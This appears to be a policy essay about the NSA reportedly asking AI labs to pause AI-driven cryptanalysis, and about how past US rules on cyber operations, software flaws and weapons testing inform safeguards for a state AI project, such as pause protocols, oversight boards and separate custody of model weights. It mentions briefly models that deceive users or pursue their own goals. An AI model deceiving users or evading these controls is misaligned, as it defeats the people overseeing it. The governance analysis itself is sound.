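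In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They promptly told the government. The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers.

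*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios on December 6, gives the fullest account of what happened in private. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and a civilian testing center that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work and finish it.

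The New York Times had reported a few days earlier that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Reuters then reported that Google had paused too. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Anthropic had been on hold since October and that Google had nearly stopped in November (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

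The NSA's public account begins on December 2, when it urged organizations to move to post-quantum encryption immediately. It warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to unlock later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Large technology companies backed the call (Chan, 2026, *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*). On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports of a pause and denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

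The denial and the reports can both be true. A pause in one branch of mathematics would leave the companies free to train stronger models, so an official could ask for it and still truthfully deny slowing AI in general. The companies announced no pause in their statement, but they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when". His remark is the best evidence on the record that the government was directing some of this research. The NSA probably did ask for a pause, though the exact terms remain uncertain.

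A pause also has drawbacks. One of Reuters' sources said it had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the company gave up as much as two-thirds of its lead in this field, though not in AI as a whole. Anthropic and OpenAI argued in their statement that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This is a sound argument for publishing a finding or warning the people it affects, but a weaker one for continuing to develop an attack, because someone could steal the results and use them before defenders had finished upgrading.

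### Caution or monopoly

The NSA's request has two plausible explanations. The agency may have judged that broken encryption would hurt the public and accepted slower research while organizations upgraded. Or it may have wanted to stop everyone else from finding, publishing or losing these weaknesses while it kept working on them itself. The second explanation would fit the argument about early use very well.

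| Question | Caution reading predicts | Monopoly reading predicts | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the NSA ask companies to pause? | Yes | Yes | Several news reports say it did |
| Would its own attack research slow down? | Yes, or it would serve only defense | No, and it might grow | Secret |
| Would it warn the public? | As soon as it safely could | Late, or only when the secret was about to get out | It warned the public months after the companies first told it of their progress |
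| Would it want to see findings first? | Yes, with a deadline for telling defenders | Yes, with no deadline | It is considering a "first look" rule; the terms are unknown |
| When would the restrictions end? | As organizations finish upgrading | They would stay | Too early to tell |

The pause would be expected under either reading, so it doesn't favor one over the other. The public warning is the best evidence of caution, because once a foreign ministry switches to post-quantum encryption, the NSA can no longer use the old weakness to read its new messages. The agency had kept EternalBlue secret for more than five years, but this time it warned the public within months. VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies expected.

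However, the agency may have lost less by giving the warning than it seems. At least two companies had found weaknesses independently, so others would probably find them too, which gave the weaknesses low persistence in Axelrod and Iliev's terms. Upgrading encryption also doesn't protect messages that someone has already recorded. The NSA warned about adversaries who store encrypted data, but it also intercepts foreign communications, and an attack on the old mathematics would let it read whatever it has stored.

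The rules that the agency is reportedly considering fit the monopoly reading somewhat better. According to the Reuters report in Geo News, they include security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography, limits on what customers can ask commercial models to do, and a first look at significant findings. Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work. A cautious agency might also want these rules, because it can't warn defenders about a weakness it doesn't know about. If someone started with even odds, and thought the public warning twice as likely on the caution reading and the first-look proposal twice as likely on the monopoly reading, the odds would still be even.

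Both readings could be true, because a pause would suit the NSA's offensive and defensive staff alike. The most useful missing fact is what the small team does. Testing which systems are vulnerable and helping to fix them would fit the caution reading. If the team is instead trying to turn a mathematical weakness into a working attack, the NSA has effectively obtained a small state project in one field. VandeHei's report suggests that completing such an attack would take a lot of computing power, so a request for chips would be a sign of this work, but nobody has reported one.

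Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish upgrading their own systems in the first half of 2027, and other organizations will take longer. If the NSA relaxes its restrictions as important systems become safe, caution will look like a much better explanation for them than a desire to keep a monopoly. The reverse will be true if the agency extends them to research on the new standards.

Even if officials acted out of caution, the episode should reassure a safety team only a little. Officials asked for a pause because they worried about theft and code-breaking, which intelligence agencies have understood for a century, not because a model might deceive its users or pursue its own goals. The NSA also gave up nothing that it was known to be using. The evidence of restraint would be much stronger if the agency stopped reading foreign messages because its own model had failed a safety test.

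Critics doubt that the restrictions would work. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not, because nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that other independent experts and large technology companies also think controls would harm national security. A clearance requirement would be the strictest American limit on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the export and use of strong encryption. But the NSA may need only a delay. Six months of secrecy could help defenders who are upgrading, or an agency with a large archive of intercepted messages.

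### Less public testing

Outsiders could judge the government's reasons better if they knew what the models could do. Until June, some of that information came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. CAISI is a civilian testing center within the Commerce Department's standards institute, and the companies told it about their progress in cryptography. On June 9, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the center. A June 26 letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) cited other reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results for frontier models.

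Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House to let the center keep publishing as far as possible. He argued that open results help researchers outside the government and that AI companies trust the center's experts. He pointed out that its published tests had exposed security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, which helped American businesses avoid them. Budd praised the NSA's expertise and accepted that adversaries might steal American technology, so he was objecting to the loss of public research rather than to the NSA having a role.

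It makes sense to keep some results secret. A detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help a criminal do the same, and even a high score shows a foreign spy service which model to steal. But this doesn't justify withholding every result. The center could publish a general rating, or delay publication until companies had fixed the flaws its testers found. Without published results, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA has exaggerated a model's danger to keep others from having it, or played the danger down to avoid a delay.

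Because the classified benchmark measures hacking ability, it would also miss much of what a safety team worries about. A model that deceived its users but hacked poorly might never qualify for review. The Congressional Research Service sees a broader shift in federal policy from safety, such as giving models human values, to security, such as protecting them from attack. Security measures can give a government much more control over who has a model without showing whether the model is trustworthy.

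VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". That phrase might refer only to Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, in which case it adds nothing new. If it includes other models, the government has restrained AI far more than the public record suggests.

### The Super Intelligence Force

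On October 4, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. The task force coordinates federal work on AI and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). Trump announced the task force days after AI executives visited the White House and, by his account, signed a voluntary agreement to police themselves.

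VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton, since no other agency has the staff to test the best models and handle a sudden encryption crisis. This guess is reasonable, but Trump said the group's purpose was to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests, and he did not give it a public mandate to slow anything down.

The group's members also have different incentives. Clayton could use the group to settle disputes between agencies that want a model and officials who want to wait, and a state project would need that kind of authority. But he is also responsible for agencies that want the best models for their own missions. The other member from the national security side is Emil Michael, who pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on military use and whose department has orders to adopt new models within 30 days of their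 release. The heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office are also members.

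## Rules and institutions that have limited use

Clayton's task force could settle a dispute between an agency and a safety team, but only as the president wanted. A state project would also need rules that still bind its leaders when they are impatient. The US government has had such rules for cyberattacks, software flaws and new weapons, and how those rules have worked gives some idea of what to expect.

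### Approving cyberattacks before and after 2018

In October 2012, President Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), a top-secret policy on hacking operations. The Guardian published it in June 2013 after Edward Snowden leaked it, according to EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity*.

The White House directive *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy* required the president's specific approval for any cyber operation likely to have "significant consequences". These included deaths, retaliation, and serious damage to property, the economy or foreign relations. Agencies had to coordinate their plans with the State, Justice and Homeland Security departments, among others, and take unresolved policy questions to an interagency working group. They also had to weigh the intelligence they might lose, the security of the internet and the risk of setting an unwelcome precedent.

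PPD-20 did not change the existing procedures for electronic spying unless an operation was likely to have significant consequences. This is a large gap for a state project, since signals intelligence agencies are likely to be its first users. The head of the agency proposing the operation judged whether the consequences would be significant. In an emergency, the defense secretary could act without the president's approval if the action was defensive, limited and nonlethal.

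President Trump replaced PPD-20 in August 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), a classified policy that delegates approval of military cyber operations to the defense secretary. The best public evidence of its effect comes from an anonymous defense official quoted in C4ISRNET's *New authorities mean lots of new missions at Cyber Command* (2019). The official could count the operations in "8, 9, 10 years under the old decision process" on "less than two fingers". Since August 2018 there had been "many more", but nobody would give a number. Taken literally, the old total was at most one, so even two operations in the eight months to April 2019 would be an annual rate at least 24 times as high.

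The old total can't include everything, because the United States carried out cyber operations against the Islamic State in those years. The official was probably leaving out operations within a military action the president had already approved, which PPD-20 exempted. The eight-to-ten-year period also began well before PPD-20, which lasted less than six years. Officials had already held back from attacking Iraqi banks in 2003 and Libyan radars in 2011, so the directive can't have caused all of the restraint.

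Chesney (2019) pointed out in *CYBERCOM's Out-of-Network Operations* that much else changed in 2018. Congress classed secret military cyber operations as a traditional military activity, which exempted them from the rules for covert action. Cyber Command adopted a doctrine of constant contact with adversaries, its staff had more experience, and the midterm elections gave it an urgent mission. Trump presumably also wanted more operations, and if so, the new memorandum was partly a result of that. Delegation probably still mattered a good deal, because a force doesn't become many times more experienced in eight months. But nobody outside the government can say how much of the increase delegation explains.

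Critics of PPD-20 said that it caused needless delay, while its defenders valued it for making agencies consider the repercussions of an attack, according to WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says*. Delay most restrains the use of capabilities that are likely to stop working soon. An exploit with a 50% chance of lasting a year has about a 71% chance of still working after a six-month review, compared with about 95% for an exploit with a 90% chance of lasting the year.

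A president could easily override PPD-20. Its rules applied "except as otherwise lawfully directed by the President", and Trump needed only a signature to replace it with NSPM-13. Congress did not see the new memorandum for more than a year, MeriTalk reported. The delegation has since been hard to reverse quietly. After reports in 2022 that President Biden was changing the approval process, Representative Mike Gallagher publicly urged him to leave it alone, arguing that fast cyber operations deter Russia (WisPolitics' *U.S. Rep. Gallagher urges President to preserve National Security Policy Memorandum 13*). No public count shows whether operations fell afterwards.

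### Deciding which software flaws to keep

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) is the government's procedure for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for hacking. Jason Healey and Daniel trace it to flaws so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to disclose them. Its board includes the NSA, Cyber Command, the CIA and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, State and Energy. Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes how it works:

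1. An agency that finds an unknown flaw sends a description to the board's secretariat and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day. They have five days to explain how either choice would affect their work.
3. If the agencies can't agree, the board votes.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to carry it out.
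5. If the board keeps the flaw, it reconsiders every year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or foreign governments are exploiting it.

The board can also limit how agencies use a flaw, or warn only selected organizations. Under the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), it should favor disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. But the board has no reliable way to estimate the risk to the public. Katie Moussouris, who used to work on security strategy at Microsoft, told Zetter Zero Day that even software makers struggle to estimate it, because they don't know every hospital device or power plant that contains their code.

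Agencies don't have to submit flaws that they buy under a nondisclosure agreement or receive from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. They only have to report these flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members how many they excluded. An agency that wants to avoid a vote therefore has a reason to buy a flaw instead of looking for one.

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) began in 2010, but agencies largely ignored it for the first three years. Only the NSA reviewed the software flaws it held, and it did so internally. The government has since said that it discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. The only annual figures it has published are in the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). They show that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, including 29 new ones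 and 10 that the board had previously kept secret. ODNI did not give the number of flaws kept secret, and said that the intelligence agencies do not track how many disclosed flaws software makers went on to fix.

If those 29 were 90% of the new flaws, the board kept about three new ones secret that year. At that rate, the ten old flaws it released would have taken about three years to accumulate. Either the board was emptying an old stockpile or it usually keeps more flaws than the 90% figure suggests.

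Frontier models could find flaws faster than the board can review them. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 for the year on November 13, 2026, more than double the total for all of 2025. A state project whose model found 1,000 flaws a year would send the board about four every working day. The board would have to decide by formula or let the agencies decide for themselves. Even if the board kept up, it would not limit how much anyone used the model, because it rules only on the flaws the model finds.

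An administration can rewrite the process at any time. Healey told Zetter Zero Day that he could easily imagine the default switching from disclosure to secrecy. The law covers only reporting. The statute, reproduced on Congress.wiki, requires the administration to tell the congressional intelligence committees about any change. This is a real but small constraint, since the committees can't veto the change.

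### Testing weapons independently

Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after rifles had jammed in Vietnam and the Sergeant York antiaircraft gun had failed its tests. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* explains that operational tests check whether a weapon is useful in combat as well as whether it meets its specifications. The office reports to both the defense secretary and Congress, so a service that wants a weapon quickly can't be the only judge of whether it works.

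When Hegseth cut staff at the Pentagon's independent testing office in May 2025, he complained of redundant work that slowed weapons delivery (Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025)). He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025).

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that authorized civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The team that assesses cybersecurity fell from ten posts to five, then rose to nine. The list of programs under oversight shrank from 265 to 173, though GAO found that several factors contributed to that decline.

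A letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) quotes more of GAO's findings. Some of the remaining staff had to cover kinds of warfare they didn't know. For about two months they had no access to the central test data, because Hegseth had ended the support of the contractor that managed it. The testing office also lost senior civilians whose rank had helped it deal with military leaders as near equals. By the end of July its unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website.

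GAO concluded that the armed forces were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. It was also concerned that the services were using faster purchasing routes to avoid operational tests. The office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programs on one such route. A service in a hurry to field AI would probably choose a route like that.

Hegseth could weaken the testing office without overruling any of its results. His actions led to a GAO audit and angry letters from Congress, a stronger reaction than Trump faced for replacing PPD-20, and the office's staff later grew, possibly in response to the criticism. A safety team in a state AI project therefore needs protection for its budget, data and senior posts as much as it needs a right to object.

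### Seven safety features for a state project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for a government AGI project. The table's last two columns are judgments based largely on how the older arrangements fared.

| Feature | What it would do | Who could override it | Cost of overriding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Send urgent warnings to the top; protect dissenters | Project director, by discouraging reports | Leaders learn of dangers late |
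| Pause protocols | Let any technical worker halt a training run | President, by ordering staff to resume | Resignations, leaks, an open breach with the board |
| Board oversight | Approve training runs, deployments and new permissions | President, by replacing members; Congress, by changing the law | A confirmation fight or a lawsuit |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Check the safety work and estimate the risk separately | Whoever controls their budgets | Little until something fails |
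| Geopolitics division | Track rivals and plan for crises | President, by relying on other advisers | Worse estimates of the lead |
| Verification project | Develop ways to check compliance with a treaty | Congress or the Energy Department, by cutting funds | A weaker position in negotiations |
| Automated research plan | Limit how far AI may speed up research | President, or a board under pressure | Research that people can no longer monitor |

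A president who wanted a model for a mission next week would have little reason to interfere with most of these measures. Audits and treaty research wouldn't get in the way of such a request, but the board and the pause protocols would. The warning system might even appeal to the president. Hastings-Woodhouse would base it on CRITIC, a channel for urgent intelligence that, in its first year, cut the time to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

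Under the pause protocols, a worker who saw signs of imminent danger could stop a training run through a designated colleague. The worker might have to justify the halt in writing within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. Restarting would require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going ahead is safe, and the board would make the final decision. The president could order a halt alone but, on paper, not a restart.

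This protects a training run much better than it limits operational use. An agency that had a finished model could keep using it while the project's next training run was paused. The project would need a separate procedure for recalling models from missions, with someone in each agency responsible for switching them off.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board binding authority and fill it with civilians who have technical expertise. The Manhattan Project's Interim Committee could only advise. The board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities can demand access and a reply to its recommendations, but the Energy Department may reject them. The closest model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five members make binding rules. But Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, and a president who can replace members doesn't need to defy their vote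 to get a different decision.

The board's remit is a larger problem. Hastings-Woodhouse would confine it as far as possible to technical safety and leave the strategic use of models to others, so that a few experts don't gain too much power. She admits that there is no clear line between the two. The board would not vote if the NSA asked to search Chinese networks with a model already cleared for that kind of access. But if the same mission meant connecting the model to outside networks for the first time, it would count as an expansion of permissions and need a supermajority. Agencies would quickly learn to describe their requests in ways that avoid a vote.

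A wartime commander would find it harder than a president to override the board, because he could not dismiss its members or change its rules. He would have to persuade the defense secretary or the president to take up his case. The board could therefore stop many requests from commanders, unless the project had an emergency exception that let them decide what counted as an emergency.

### Reserved chips and separate custody

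A state project could also reserve a fixed share of its computing power for safety work. In the earlier example, where the agencies took 40% of the chips and rivals sped up, reserving half of all the chips would increase safety work from the equivalent of 2.7 months to 4.5 months. Training would get 10% of the chips instead of 30%, so the people building the next model would want to break the rule as much as the agencies would.

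OpenAI made the best-known promise to reserve computing power for safety work in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of what it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. It disbanded the team within a year, and Fortune reported that the team had never received its share. A project director could break a similar promise by approving one exception at a time, with no visible consequences. Breaking it would be harder if the safety team had its own data center and budget line, and an auditor published how many chips the team used. The president could still take the chips in a crisis, but he would have to do it openly. A reserve also doesn't protect the project's lead over rivals, so it can't make up for months lost when they speed up.

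Under separate custody, a custodian independent of the customer agencies would hold the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The agencies would send their requests to the custodian's computers. The custodian could limit the volume of use, watch for faults and withdraw the model. Anthropic had none of these powers over the copies it delivered to the military, so it relied on a contract to limit their use.

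The president could order the custodian to transfer the model to an agency, as Truman did when he gave the Air Force nine bomb cores in 1951. Transferring a model would be more serious, because an agency could copy it and no later president could be sure of getting every copy back. Custody would also cause problems even if nobody overrode it. A warship that lost its connection would lose access to the model, and intelligence agencies would have to let the custodian see their requests or accept that nobody was checking the answers. The government might compromise by giving ships a weaker model and keeping the strongest one at home.

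### What defense laws have achieved

Congress can set limits through the defense authorization act it passes each year, and a statute should be harder to override than a directive. These acts have both tightened and loosened limits, and the 2018 provision on cyber operations loosened them. The act for fiscal year 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. That policy covers only this use and carries no penalty.

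The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have mostly overridden such provisions by doing less than they require. The act for fiscal year 2020 required yearly reports on the VEP, including public figures, but ODNI had released figures for only one year when Zetter Zero Day wrote about them. The act for fiscal year 2026 told the defense secretary to request enough money for the testing office. Senator Warren's office argues in its letter that he has not done so. The Pentagon also missed the deadlines for the AI testing bodies that Congress had authorized.

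A department that misses a deadline faces little more than critical letters. Congress could strengthen the penalty by withholding money for a deployment until the testing body existed and had reported. It could still waive that condition in the next act, and a president at war would probably ask it to.

### The case against strict insulation

Strong limits on use can do harm. If a project's model found a flaw in hospital software, criminals might find the same flaw while the board spent weeks on a safety case. A supermajority rule makes this worse, because a cautious minority could block a defensive tool that most of the board considered safe. Gallagher's worry about deterrence would also apply if rivals knew that American commanders needed a committee's permission to respond.

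Speed doesn't always help defenders. Hendrix and Faler list outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA in a single week of November 2026, which suggested that hurried repairs were breaking things. A project could often help defenders by running its model internally and sending them tested repairs, without giving them the model.

The objection about accountability is harder to answer, because voters can't remove a panel of AI specialists the way they can remove a president. It is also unclear who would qualify for the panel, since many machine learning researchers are, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, unfamiliar with the basic ideas of catastrophic AI risk. A project that could refuse everyone would also be dangerous if its own staff wanted power, and she includes an internal coup among the crises it should plan for.

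One compromise would let the president overrule the board, but only through a signed order that named the mission, gave reasons, went to Congress within days and expired after a month. A determined president could still overrule the board, but the requirement would prevent officials from claiming approval he never gave and make him consider each case, which Truman barely did before Hiroshima. Defensive work could have a faster route modeled on PPD-20's emergency exception, but someone outside the agency that wanted to act would decide whether the emergency was real.
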